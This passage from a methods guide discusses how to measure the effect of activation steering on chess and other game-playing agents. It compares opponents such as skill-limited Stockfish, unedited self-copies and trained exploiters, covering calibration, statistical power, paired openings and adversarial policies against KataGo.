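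The depth rule is easy to overlook. In the code, level 0 chooses its move from the scores at depth 1 and ignores the later search. (Even at depth 1, the engine follows up captures before it scores a move.) Frisoni and colleagues, however, write that the levels do not limit search depth, and that level 0 can still look deep before choosing the wrong move. A 2026 copy of Stockfish has the same rule, which was already in place in 2019. According to a change note reproduced in *Stockfish* (2019), the whole-number levels "pick Depths".

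Karvonen's timing tests are consistent with the code. Level 0 with 0.1 seconds per move scored 51% against itself, and 45% against versions with either 1 or 10 seconds, so a hundredfold increase in time made little difference. The slower versions' small advantage may arise because a shallow search can reuse analysis the engine stored on earlier turns. Karvonen found that search time matters much more at higher levels.

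### Limits on depth, nodes, time and simulations

A researcher can also weaken an engine by letting it search less and then play the best move it has found. With a depth limit, the engine looks a fixed number of moves ahead. It usually punishes a mistake if the refutation lies within that range and misses it otherwise. The engine will usually make the same error each time the same position arises, so an edited agent that finds a trap just beyond the engine's range may win with it repeatedly.

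A node limit fixes the amount of calculation, so the depth varies, and complicated positions tend to get a shallower search than simple ones. A time limit has a similar effect, but it also makes the opponent's strength depend on the computer. If the edited agent's games run on a busier machine than the unedited agent's, the engine will search fewer nodes in those games and the edit will seem to help. Karvonen limited Stockfish to 100,000 nodes per move in the skill experiment partly to avoid this variation.

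A search limit can also be combined with a skill level, as in the eight computer levels on Lichess, according to Lichess' *Stockfish level and its rating*. Level 5 there means skill 7 with a maximum depth of 5 and 300 milliseconds per move. The depth limit ends the search before depth 8, where Stockfish would normally choose its move at skill 7. If a study reports only "Stockfish level 5", the opponent could therefore be either Lichess level 5 or Stockfish's own skill level 5, which are quite different.

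Some engines use Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of moves from simulated continuations. Researchers can adjust the strength of these engines by changing the number of simulations. Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, using six small games that included Connect Four and a simple form of poker. Their agent, a language model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 56.59% against an opponent that moved at random, 35.24% against a search with 5 simulations, and 5.40% against one with 1,000.

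A search with few simulations is weak because its estimates are poor. If a sacrifice has one precise refutation and many losing replies, a few random continuations may miss the refutation, and the search will then misjudge the position. More simulations reduce this error. A skill-limited Stockfish, by contrast, may score the right move highest and still play another.

Zhang and colleagues' agent had a nearly even match only against a copy of itself. The next closest opponents were a player that ignores the position and a search that uses it badly. Switching between these two changes both the opponent's strength and the kind of mistake the agent faces, so either could explain a different result for an edit.

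### The calibrated ratings of skill levels

Frisoni and colleagues give the official Elo estimates for the Stockfish levels that studies of chess language models use most. Level 0 is at about 1320, level 1 at 1468 and level 5 at 2204. The estimates come from matches between Stockfish at various levels and versions of another engine, Stash. They are on the scale of the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), which rate engines by their games against each other.

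The scale comes from engine games, so a level's rating is weak evidence of which human players it would match. Larry Kaufman, a chess engine developer, notes in a forum thread that engine ratings are known to overstate differences in strength between people (Kaufman, in *elo ratings in stockfish*). Frisoni and colleagues treat the engine ratings as human ones when they place levels 0 and 1 among intermediate amateurs.

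An earlier calibration had similar problems. In 2019, the Stockfish developer Joost VandeVondele added an option that lets users request an Elo rating, which the engine converts to a skill level. He called the link to CCRL "a bit weak" in the accompanying note (VandeVondele, 2019, *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247*). Two reference engines were about 200 points apart in the calibration matches but 300 apart on CCRL. The ratings from those matches also had error margins of roughly 25 to 52 points, larger than the 23-point gain of the 16-layer Chess-GPT from the normal start.

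A level's rating also applies only under the conditions used to calibrate it. The current calibration gave each player two minutes plus one second per move, far more time than most studies allow. A level's strength can also change between versions. In 2015, Stockfish's developers weakened the lowest levels because level 0 was still too strong for many beginners (Costalba, 2015, *Dev Builds » 20150129-2135*). At full strength, Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17. Part of such a gain may carry over to the lower levels, since they use the same evaluation to score candidate moves.

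Even with a perfect calibration, the agent's rating would depend on the rules of the match. If level 0 is rated 1320, the unedited 16-layer Chess-GPT would be rated about 1464 from Karvonen's games and 1349 from those of Frisoni and colleagues. The calibrated ratings can help a researcher choose a level to try first, but the scores of the edited and unedited agents in the same series of matches are a better guide to the effect of an edit.

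### Unsound attacks against a weakened engine

Steering the Leela network away from safe play helped in puzzles, where the attack is known to work. In whole games, the steered network would also attack when it should not, and how much this hurts its results depends on the kinds of mistakes its opponent makes.

Suppose the steered network gives up a knight in a position where one reply refutes the sacrifice and the others lose. In this invented example, the network scores 20% if the engine finds the refutation and 95% if it does not, and the quiet move that the unsteered network would play scores 50%. For simplicity, these scores are the same against every level. The sacrifice then scores better than the quiet move if the engine finds the refutation less than 60% of the time. If the wrong replies are three pawns worse, the formula gives level 0 a 45% chance of finding the refutation and level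 5 a 73% chance. The steering would therefore gain points against level 0 and lose them against level 5.

Level 0 would probably do worse than 45% in a real game of this kind. The calculation assumes that the refutation gets the best score, but the value of a quiet defensive move may become clear only several moves later. A search at depth 1 could rank it low or leave it out of the four candidates. Level 5, which chooses at depth 6, is more likely to identify it.

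A depth-limited engine would punish the sacrifice whenever the refutation is within its search depth. If the refutation takes longer, the engine may fail against the same sacrifice every time. An engine at full strength would punish nearly all unsound sacrifices. The Stockfish FAQ says that a player can win from a position with a negative evaluation if the opponent is weak. Its published graphs for converting evaluations into chances of winning come from games between equally strong copies of Stockfish, so they can't show what a sacrifice is worth against level 0.

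Steering helps the edited agent against a weakened opponent only if the extra blunders it provokes outweigh the material it gives away. Level 0 also blunders against quiet play, so a cautious agent can win by waiting for mistakes and avoiding its own. Steering is more likely to help against Stockfish's skill levels than against many other weak opponents, because the skill levels make their worst mistakes in positions with only one good reply.

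Frisoni and colleagues report a related result from whole games, after training their ten grandmaster versions further with rewards for legal moves. All ten then drew more often against level 0 and eight won less often, which they interpret as a move towards caution. Legality improved in nine of the ten, yet the average score of the five main versions fell from 64.1% to 63.6%. Caution against an erratic opponent may have lost about as many points as the extra legal moves gained. Matches against a steadier engine could test this, but the versions with the extra training played only level 0.

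### Choosing an engine and a level

Experimenters should first run a pilot in which only the unedited agent plays. A few hundred games at each of several levels will usually show which level gives a score near 50%, where a change in strength moves the score most. With 400 games, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points, which is accurate enough. Any score between about 35% and 65% is suitable. The 8-layer Chess-GPT scored 49.6% against level 0 from the normal starting position, which is almost ideal, but both models' unedited scores were far too low when play began after random moves.

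The levels may be too far apart to give an even match. *Dev Builds » 20190701-1207* (VandeVondele, 2019) reports a step of about 143 Elo points from level 10 to level 11 in fast games. Requesting an Elo rating instead allows finer steps, because the engine can then use fractions of a level. Under the current conversion, a rating of 2000 corresponds to level 4.2, approximately.

The pilot games should not count towards the final result. If the researcher picks a level because the unedited agent happened to do badly there, its score will probably rise in a new series even without the edit. If only the edited agent plays new games, that rise will look like an effect of the edit. Both agents should play new games during the same period, alternating matches on the same machines.

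The main series needs enough games to detect the effect the researcher hopes to find. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level requires about 4,400 games per agent if there are no draws, and somewhat fewer if there are many. Karvonen's 5,000 games per condition were therefore about right for detecting the small gains from the normal start, and far more than needed for the large gains after random moves.

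The engine should have a node limit, not a time limit. A report should state the engine's version, skill level and memory settings, what happens after an illegal move, and how very long games end. Karvonen stopped games after 90 turns, because longer games did not fit in the model's input, and counted a lead of more than one pawn in Stockfish's evaluation as a win. A lead of that size is far from a certain win against a weak engine, so an edit that makes games longer could change the score through this rule alone.

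Stockfish seeds its random number generator from the computer's clock, so a researcher cannot give both agents the same sequence of random choices without changing the code. Both agents can still play from the same set of openings, once with each colour. Varied openings are essential against an engine limited only by depth or nodes. If the engine's replies are fixed and the agent always plays its most probable move, a thousand games from one position may all be identical.

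Endgame tablebases store perfect play for positions with few pieces. Until July 2026, using them with a reduced skill level could make Stockfish crash or return an illegal move (Macůrek, 2026, *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817*). A match program that counts this as a loss for the engine would give the agent unearned points, and an edited agent that reaches more endgames would receive more of them.

Testing at a second skill level shows whether the effect changes with the opponent's strength, but not whether it depends on how Stockfish chooses its mistakes, because Stockfish uses the same formula at both levels. To test that, the researcher needs a second engine that is weak in a different way, such as one limited to a small number of nodes, set so that the unedited agent again scores about 50%. If the steered Leela network gains 6 points against the skill-limited engine and loses 2 against the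 node-limited one, the opponents' average strength can't easily explain the difference. The likely cause is that the skill-limited engine's random blunders let unsound attacks succeed.

### Tuning an edit on its test opponent

A steering edit has several settings, including the layers, the strength α and the method for computing the vector. Karvonen tried a range of these in games against Stockfish and reports the best result for each model, with no mention of a separate opponent for the final test. This can inflate the result because the setting with the best score will often have been partly lucky. If a researcher tested ten settings that had no effect, each in 5,000 games with a true score near 70%, the best would exceed its true score by about 1 point on average. Karvonen does not say how many settings the search covered, but a bias of that size would account for over a third of the 2.7-point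 gain from the normal start. It would hardly affect the 26.5-point gain after random moves. An alternative vector made from the probe also reached 42.2% there, so that result does not depend on one lucky setting.

Retesting the chosen setting in new games removes this bias, but the setting may still suit only the opponent it was tuned against. In the Leela example, a strong push against caution might score best against level 5, which by the formula misses more than a quarter of the refutations in the earlier calculation, while a milder push might score best against an engine that finds nearly all of them. A researcher who tuned α against level 5 would then choose the strong push, and new games against level 5 would confirm that choice.

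The test therefore needs an opponent that was not used for tuning. A researcher could choose the settings in games against a skill-limited Stockfish, fix them, and then run the test against a different engine with different openings. The pilot for that second engine should again use only the unedited agent. Trying the edited agent at several levels and keeping the one where it does best would tune the opponent to suit the edit.

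## Testing against an unedited copy of the same agent

When the edited agent plays the unedited one, the researcher doesn't have to choose an engine and a level. The opponent is close to the right strength, and it doesn't make the deliberate blunders of a weakened Stockfish. The match also needs far fewer games than a comparison through an outside engine. But the two players agree in most positions and share most of their mistakes, so the result can overstate or understate the edit's effect against other opponents.

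### Why one match is enough

Measuring an edit's effect normally takes two scores, one for the edited agent and one for the unedited agent. When the opponent is the unedited agent itself, the second score requires no games. Suppose the agent averages w points with White when it plays itself. Black gets whatever White does not, so the agent averages 1 − w with Black. If it plays every opening once with each colour, its score is

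(w + 1 − w)/2 = 0.5

White's advantage of moving first cancels out, and the effect is simply the edited agent's score in the match minus 0.5.

The variance of an average explains why fewer games are needed. Let σ² be the variance of a single game's result and N the total number of games the researcher can run.

- In a match against the copy, all N games measure the edited agent's score, so the estimated effect has variance σ²/N.
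- In a comparison through an engine, each agent plays N/2 games. Each average has variance 2σ²/N, and their difference has variance 4σ²/N.

Comparing the two agents through an engine therefore takes four times as many games as a direct match for the same precision, if σ² is similar in all the matches, as it is when the players are nearly equal. To detect a difference of 3 percentage points, the two-arm design of the previous section needs about 8,800 games, while a match against the unedited copy needs about 2,200.

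The saving shrinks if a researcher tests many edits, because all of them can be compared with the same series of games between the unedited agent and the engine. With ten edits and the best division of games, the engine design needs about 1.7 times as many games as ten matches against the copy. However, any chance error in the shared series affects all ten estimates, so if the unedited agent happened to do badly in it, all ten edits will look better than they are.

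The baseline of 50% also requires equal conditions. Steering adds a little computation to every move, so an edited agent that uses search would examine fewer positions than its copy under a time limit. Limiting nodes instead of time prevents this. Researchers can check the setup by running the steering code with α set to zero. If both networks always play their most probable move, the two games from each opening will then be identical and the score must be exactly 50%. Any other score indicates a fault in the match program.

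### Editing both sides

The symmetry argument applies to any agent that plays itself, including an edited one. If a researcher makes the same edit to both players in a symmetric zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the score stays at 50% however the edit affects their strength. A chess network edited to give away its queen in every game would still score 50% against itself. The match can show changes in style, such as more sacrifices or fewer draws, but not whether the agent became stronger.

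The "unedited" copy can receive the edit by accident. A match program may load the network once and use it for both players. If the steering code stays on when the opponent moves, both players are edited, and the result looks like a finding that the edit has no effect. Researchers can catch this mistake by recording the copy's move probabilities during the match and comparing them with those of the original network.

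In games that are not zero-sum, editing both players can change the outcome for both. In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) steered a 12-billion-parameter language model in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each of ten rounds, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each serves one year in prison if both cooperate and three years if both defect. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves five years.

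When Ong and colleagues steered both players towards agreeableness, the pair served 60% fewer years in total than an unsteered pair. Two players serve at least 20 years over ten rounds, so the unsteered pairs must have served about 50 or more of a possible 60. Editing both players therefore had nearly the largest effect possible in the game.

The agreeable players also served the most years in prison. In a separate test against an opponent that always defected, steering towards agreeableness raised the median rate of cooperation from 0 to 0.44. Each time the player cooperates with this opponent, it serves two extra years, which adds up to about nine years over ten rounds at the median rate. The edit helps when both players have it but harms a player who has it alone, so a study of such a game needs to report both pairings.

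The condition labels in one negotiation study are easy to misread as a similar contrast. In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) had two language models haggle over second-hand goods, with Llama-3.1-8B as the buyer and Mistral-7B as the seller. Their steering method, STAR, added a vector for cooperative counter-offers to the buyer's activations. They compared four conditions, labelled UU, US, SU and SS. According to their description of the procedure, the letters stand for Llama's two turns, and only Llama ever received the vector, but some of their table captions describe SS as "both agents steered".

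| Label | Buyer's first turn | Buyer's second turn | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| UU | Unsteered | Unsteered | Unsteered |
| US | Unsteered | Steered | Unsteered |
| SU | Steered | Unsteered | Unsteered |
| SS | Steered | Steered | Unsteered |

The study therefore has no condition in which both sides were edited. Steering both of the buyer's turns raised the share of its messages expressing gratitude from 18% to 51% and the share containing indirect requests from 12% to 45%. The differences in agreement rate and price were small enough to be due to chance.

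The misreading affects one of the study's conclusions. Chebrolu and colleagues found no clear difference in politeness between SS and US, and concluded that steering works within each agent and does not depend on the pair. But SS and US differ only in whether the same buyer was steered one turn earlier, so comparing them cannot show how two steered agents would affect each other. The seller, Mistral, also had instructions to consider a sensible counter-offer if the buyer was polite and gave good reasons, and to stay firm if the buyer was rude, so it was instructed to reward much of the behavior the edit produced.

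Steering both negotiators would be a worthwhile experiment. A lower price helps the buyer at the seller's expense, but a deal can benefit both, so the edit might raise the agreement rate without shifting the average price. Because buyer and seller have different roles, the 50% baseline would not apply, and researchers would have to let each model play both roles.

### Why a copy can enlarge an effect

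An edited agent and its unedited copy evaluate most positions alike. Neither gains much from the other's ordinary moves, so a single difference introduced by the edit may decide the game. Against an unrelated engine, many other differences in evaluation also affect the result, so the edit has less influence on it.

In a simple model, the edited agent wins when e + Z is positive, where e is the advantage from the edit and Z is the sum of everything else that affects the game. If Z is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the expected score is Φ(e/s), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Suppose e = 0.1, with s = 0.5 against the copy and s = 1 against an unrelated engine of equal strength (all invented numbers). With the same advantage, the edited agent scores 57.9% against the copy (about 55 Elo) and 54.0% against the engine (about 28 Elo).

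Engine developers have long experience with such matches because they often test a change by playing the new version of a program against the old one. The reports below are practitioners' accounts from forum discussions. Most lack game counts and error margins, and all concern changes to a program's code, not edits to activations.

The Stockfish developer Tord Romstad wrote in *On engine testing again!* that his team relied almost entirely on matches between versions. He said that these tend to exaggerate differences in strength, which he considered an advantage because it makes small improvements easier to detect. In the invented example above, the copy match needs a quarter of the games at equal effect size, and the doubled effect reduces the number by about another factor of four, to roughly a sixteenth.

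Romstad's team mainly needed to know whether a change helped, but an interpretability researcher often wants to report how much an edit changes playing strength, and the exaggeration biases that estimate. The right claim in the example would be that steering gained 55 Elo against the unedited network. A reader who took this for the gain against other engines would overestimate that gain by a factor of two.

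Matches between versions and matches against other engines sometimes disagree even about whether a change makes the engine stronger or weaker. In the same discussion as Romstad, his colleague Joona Kiiski reported that this happened quite often with changes to the shape of the search, but rarely with changes to how the engine evaluates positions, with passed pawns and king safety as possible exceptions. King safety is a natural target for concept edits, so that exception may matter more to interpretability research than the general pattern. Kiiski still preferred matches between versions when computing time was limited, calling them "a bit broken compass", and recommended testing against other engines before a release.

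Romstad accepted that a single change might help against the old version and hurt against other engines, but added that the sum of many such changes had so far always improved Stockfish against other engines too. This is reassuring for a team that accumulates hundreds of changes, because individual errors can average out, but they can't when a paper tests only one edit.

### Shared blind spots

An unedited copy can also hide an effect, because it never creates some of the situations in which the edit matters. In *Issue with self play testing*, CRoberson, the developer of the engine Ares, describes a likely case. A change to king safety made Ares better at recognising a certain type of attack, both as attacker and as defender. The new version launched these attacks against the old one and gained 28 Elo. But the old version never launched them, so the match did not test the new version's improved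 defence. CRoberson suspected the true gain might be twice as large.

Other developers in the discussion replied that matches between versions usually overestimate a gain, and one explained that other engines may already be able to defend against the attack. Both arguments can be right about the same change. Because the old version lacks the added knowledge, the new attacks look too effective against it and the new defence goes untested. CRoberson reported no matches against other engines that would show which error was larger.

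Another developer in the thread, the author of the engine Andscacs, had spent a month testing every change against both the previous version and Stockfish. Changes were often good against one and bad against the other. This is weaker evidence of reversals than it sounds, because chance can produce the same pattern. If a change has no effect, two independent tests will disagree about its direction half the time.

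The steered Leela network, which gives less attention to threats against it, could run into the same difficulty. Its unsteered copy tends to play quiet moves, so it may seldom start the attacks that would punish this neglect, and the match would then understate the harm done by the edit. Because it plays cautiously, the copy may also stop the steered network's attacks early, which would hide part of the edit's benefit. Sandmann and colleagues did not play this match, but they found that other Leela networks also identify winning moves in their intermediate layers and then discard them. Replacing the copy with another Leela network might therefore leave much of the shared bias in place.

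An edit can create a weakness that the copy can't exploit. Suppose the edit leads the agent into a theoretically lost endgame that the opponent can win only with a manoeuvre neither network has learned. The games against the copy end in draws, but a strong engine would win them. In the formula from the section on enlarged, hidden and reversed effects, the value Q(s, m) − V(s) of entering the endgame is zero against the copy and negative against the engine.

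Testing against an unedited copy may also hide part of the gain from a skill vector when the agent reads the whole game, as Karvonen's Chess-GPT does. If the vector makes one side play better moves, the unedited copy reads those moves too. It may then raise its estimate of the players' skill and play better itself. This is again an inference from the results with random openings, and the skill probe could test it.

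### Networks cut off after each layer

Sandmann and colleagues provide a rare chance to compare opponents that are versions of the same agent with outside opponents. They made 16 players from one Leela network, one choosing moves from the bare input and the others from the activations after each of the network's 15 layers. To read a move from an intermediate layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero. This is a drastic edit, so the tournament resembles a series of tests between edited and unedited versions of one agent. Layers are numbered from 0, so the player from layer 12 lacks the last two.

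In the internal tournament, every pair of players played from 200 openings with both colours. Sandmann and colleagues ran it once with each player always choosing its most probable move (400 games per pair) and once with moves sampled in proportion to their probabilities (2,000 games per pair). They also entered the players as bots on Lichess at bullet, blitz and rapid speeds, from fastest to slowest. The table gives the differences in Elo, except in the last three rows, which use Lichess ratings.

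| Test | Full network minus input | Full network minus layer 12 | Layer 12 minus input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, most probable move | 1,917 | 912 | 1,005 |
| Internal, sampled moves | 1,321 | 302 | 1,019 |
| Lichess bullet | 1,489 | 907 | 582 |
| Lichess blitz | 1,554 | 894 | 660 |
| Lichess rapid | 1,745 | 913 | 832 |

When the agents played their most probable move, the gap across the whole scale was 1,917 points among relatives and 1,489 in bullet. The gap between the full network and layer 12 was almost the same in both, at 912 and 907, so nearly all of the difference came from the weaker players. The results therefore match the exaggeration that developers describe only in the lower part of the scale, which suggests that playing relatives does not always exaggerate differences.

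Two features of the Lichess test could have compressed the lower part of the rating range. Few weak bots play there, so the weakest networks probably met the same opponents repeatedly, and their ratings would depend heavily on those matchups. The games may also have repeated themselves. The networks sampled only their first five moves in each game. If both players are deterministic after that, the same opening moves always lead to the same result, and a rating system would count each repeated game as new evidence.

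The way games ended also differed. In the internal tournament, Stockfish stopped a game once its evaluation put one side more than 13 pawns ahead. On Lichess, a weak network had to finish the game and may have drawn many won positions. The internal rule would therefore widen the gaps between weak players even if playing related networks had no special effect.

The three Lichess speeds show how much outside opponents can differ. The gap between layer 12 and the input grew from 582 points in bullet to 832 in rapid. These networks do not search, so extra time does not change their moves, and the 250-point increase must come mainly from the other bots and the separate rating pools. That increase is larger than the 173-point difference between the rapid result and the internal one.

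The method of choosing moves had an even larger effect. Among the same relatives, sampling moves reduced the gap between the full network and layer 12 from 912 Elo points to 302, which lowered the full network's expected score against layer 12 from 99.5% to 85%. An occasional unlikely move can ruin a well-played game, and this hurts a strong player's results more than a weak one's. If a researcher sampled moves in the copy match but used the most probable moves against an engine, the effect of changing methods could be mistaken for an effect of the opponent.

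The agreement between 912 and 907 is reassuring for edits that greatly damage a strong network. It is less reassuring for steering, which may shift an agent's style and change its strength by only a few dozen points. The full network also played all the other truncated versions, so its rating does not come from one match against one copy.

### Draws and paired openings

Two equal copies of a strong engine rarely beat each other. In its FAQ, Stockfish notes that top engines approach a draw rate of 100% against rivals of similar strength when they start from balanced positions. As an example of the consequences, it gives a match of 100 games with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner scores

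(19 + 79/2)/100 = 0.585

which corresponds to a difference of about 60 Elo. Among the 21 decisive games, the same player scored 90%, which would correspond to 391 Elo. The FAQ calls the match a convincing win that nevertheless yields a small Elo difference.

Draws reduce the random variation as well as the effect. The standard error of this score is about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 4.9 if every game had a winner. The 58.5% result is therefore four standard errors above an even score, whereas the same score without draws would be less than two. A researcher who calculates the error from the number of games alone could dismiss a real effect. The 95% interval still runs from about 30 to 90 Elo, so the size of the advantage is much less certain than which agent is stronger.

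The usual remedy for frequent draws is to start from positions that already favour one side. According to Stockfish's FAQ, a carefully constructed set of such openings can significantly reduce the draw rate and increase Elo differences. The agents play each opening twice, swapping colours, so each has the advantage once and the baseline stays at 50%.

On Stockfish's current scale, an advantage of 1.0 means that the favoured side wins half its games against an equally strong opponent. This example assumes the other half are draws. Suppose a hypothetical edit raises the agent's chance of winning from 50% to 55% when it has this advantage, and lowers its chance of losing from 50% to 45% when its unedited copy has it. The agent then scores 77.5% from the better side and 27.5% from the worse one. It averages 52.5%, which puts it about 17 Elo above its copy.

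Suppose the two agents initially draw 98% of their games from balanced openings and win 1% each, and the same edit changes this to 1.5% wins and 0.5% losses. The score would be 50.5%, a difference of only 3.5 Elo. The unbalanced openings make the measured effect five times as large, but they also increase random variation because fewer games are drawn. Overall, they cut the number of games needed in this example by about half.

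That saving depends on analysing the games in pairs. When an opening is unbalanced, much of the variation in results comes from which agent had the better side, and adding the two games of a pair together cancels it. If the researcher treats all the games as separate observations, the standard error in the example comes out about 40% too large. If the openings are so unbalanced that the favoured side always wins, every pair ends with one win each, and the researcher learns no more than from a series of draws.

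A difference measured this way depends on the chosen openings as well as the opponent, so the report should identify both. The technique is most useful for strong engines with search. A policy network that plays without search makes enough mistakes to produce decisive games from ordinary openings, so unusual positions would add little benefit and might distort the effect of a style edit.

Paired openings can, however, help with the problem that CRoberson described. The researcher can choose positions in which one side already has an attack against the other's king. The steered Leela network would attack in one game of each pair and defend in the other, facing an attack that its cautious copy might never have started. Separate scores for the two roles would show whether steering gains points in attack and loses them in defence. The measured loss would still depend on how well the copy punishes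 mistakes, so a stronger attacker could reveal a larger loss.

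## Testing against an opponent that learns

An unedited copy of the agent punishes only the mistakes it has already learned to exploit, and a fixed engine does not adapt when it loses. An opponent that learns can discover a new weakness and exploit it repeatedly, so it can reveal harm that the other tests miss. But its strength also changes during the study, and without a careful design, researchers will mistake the effects of its training for effects of the edit.

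### Exploiters, between-game learners and within-game adapters

| Opponent | When it changes | What its results measure |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | In a long training run against the frozen agent, until its score stops rising | How badly the agent can lose to an opponent trained only to beat it |
| Between-game learner | After each game or batch of games in the study | How long the edit's effect lasts as the opponent gains experience |
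| Within-game adapter | During a game or conversation, after which the researcher clears its memory | How the edit works against an opponent that responds to the agent's conduct so far |

An exploiter stays fixed once its training ends, so its test games need no special statistics. A within-game adapter changes its play during a game but applies the same rule to every game, and the performance difference lemma still holds if the position s includes the record of the game so far. The Mistral seller in the negotiation study by Chebrolu and colleagues was a within-game adapter.

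An opponent that learns between games causes more trouble than one that learns only within a game, because earlier games also affect its play. A language model adapts only within a game if it starts each one with an empty record, but it can also learn between games if it keeps the earlier records.

### Best response and exploitability

A best response to an agent is the strategy that gives the agent its lowest possible average score. Exploitability is the gap between that score and the score that perfect play would guarantee. If the agents play each side equally often, perfect play guarantees at least 0.5, so

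exploitability(a) = 0.5 − min u(a, o)

where the minimum is over all possible opponents o. An exploitability of 0 means that no opponent can beat the agent on average, and 0.5 means that some opponent wins every game.

An edit can improve the agent's ordinary results and make its worst case worse. Suppose that steering the Leela network away from caution raises its score against Stockfish level 5 from 50% to 56%, but lowers its score against a best response from 20% to 5%. Exploitability then rises from 0.30 to 0.45. (These numbers are invented.)

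Nobody can calculate a best response exactly in chess or Go, because the calculation would have to cover the whole game. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an opponent to approximate one. Once the researcher freezes the agent, its replies become part of the environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a way to beat it. A better exploiter may exist, so the trained opponent's results give a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

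A very strong opponent can't replace an exploiter. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random is perfect play, but on average it only ties with someone who always plays rock. Timbers and colleagues found a similar result in Leduc poker, a small card game used in research, where a nearly perfect strategy playing a weak agent won only 30% of what a best response would have won.

Exploitability has a serious limitation in chess. If a network always plays its most probable move, as Leela did in the steering experiments, an opponent that finds one winning line with each colour can repeat them in every game. The edited and unedited networks would both have an exploitability of 0.5 unless they were perfect. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess player with one such flaw has the same exploitability as a player who always resigns. They suggest measuring how much training the exploiter needs.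 Starting the games from a large set of openings also helps, because the exploiter then has to find a general weakness.

### Exploiters against KataGo

The best-known exploiters play Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They started with a random network, played it against a frozen KataGo and trained it only on its own moves. When searching, the exploiter used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained network would lose every game to the full program, so training started against an early snapshot of KataGo. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, the exploiter moved on to a later snapshot or one with more search.

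The first exploiter trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and beat it in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then blocked such passes and repeated the attack. The new exploiter, trained with about 14% as much compute as KataGo, got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the whole group. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits (search steps) per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. Even with 10 million visits per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

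The exploiter was otherwise a poor player. According to *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it convincingly. The exploiter was at a disadvantage because it used KataGo's network to predict Wang's moves, but the team expected it to lose even with an accurate model of his play. KataGo can beat professionals and still lose to an opponent that a novice beats. The matchup term is very large here, even though one of the players is at a level where the spinning-top hypothesis predicts few cycles.

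Some exploits work only against particular networks. An exploiter trained to beat an early KataGo snapshot did poorly against later ones, and the final exploiter won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. An activation edit might therefore stop an existing exploit from working but make the agent vulnerable to another.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

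- KataGo's developer had added positions with ring-shaped groups to the program's training. The resulting network never lost to the original exploiter. After further training against this network, the exploiter won 92% of games, at 8% of the defence's compute cost.
- The researchers alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. The final network beat the exploiters from all the earlier rounds, but a new one won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, with less than 5% of its training compute.
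- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different architecture. It lost 78% of games to a retrained exploiter, even with 65,536 visits.

A study that tested the first defence only against the original exploiter would have reported complete success. The same mistake is possible with an edited agent. If an exploiter trained against the unedited agent fails against the edited one, the edit may have broken only that attack without making the agent any harder to exploit.

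### Later results in other games

Agents often become harder to exploit as their ordinary play gets stronger. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), networks trained to exploit an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker earned about 1.0 per round against an early training snapshot and less against later ones. However, these networks were small, so their own limits may explain part of the decline.

Two studies from September 2026 found that head-to-head results and exploitability can also diverge. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) describes an agent for the card game Legends of Code and Magic that searches before each turn. One configuration won 50.5% of its games against the reigning champion, ByteRL. An exploiter, meaning an agent trained to beat a particular opponent, won 90.1% of games against ByteRL but only 61.9% against the searching agent. The comparison is not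 exact, because the searching agent examined fewer possible hands in the exploitability test than in the match and knew its opponent's deck. Rubin also reports only one attack on each agent, so some of the gap could be luck in training.

*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) compared five training methods in a small version of Battleship. Agents from one method beat those from the other four, with an average win rate of 62%, but were the second most exploitable. Their exploitability was 1.17, on a scale where 0 means opponents trained to exploit an agent gained nothing. Agents from the method that lost to all the others won 40% on average and had a lower exploitability of 1.02. The ranges across training runs overlap, so two individual agents could easily rank the other way round.

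None of these studies edited activations. They show that a gain in ordinary games does not rule out a new weakness, but they do not estimate how often steering creates one.

### When learning between games becomes a confounder

An opponent that learns between games may be a different opponent in each arm of a study, even if the program is the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that the learner starts level with the unedited agent, gains 60 Elo points between the two arms, and doesn't improve within an arm. The edit is worth +40 Elo against any version of the learner.

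| Design | Unedited agent's score | Edited agent's score | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner restarted for each arm | 50.0% | 55.7% | +40 Elo |
| Unedited agent plays first | 50.0% | 47.1% | −20 Elo |
| Edited agent plays first | 41.5% | 55.7% | +100 Elo |

When the opponent learns, a helpful edit looks harmful if the unedited agent plays first, and two and a half times as good as it is if the edited agent plays first.

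Averaging the two orders gives the correct +40, but only because the learner gains the same amount from either agent. If the edited agent attacks more, the learner may get more practice at defending against it. Suppose the learner gains 100 points after playing the edited agent and 60 after playing the unedited one. The apparent effect is then +140 when the edited agent plays first and −20 when it plays second, which average +60. Experimenters call this a carry-over effect, because one arm changes the conditions in the next.

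Alternating the two agents game by game keeps the learner's strength similar in both arms, but the learner then learns from games against both agents, so the study can't show how it would have developed against the edited agent alone.

Restarting the learner solves the problem. It will still improve at different rates in the two arms, but the edit now causes that difference, so the learning is a mediator and should count as part of the measured effect.

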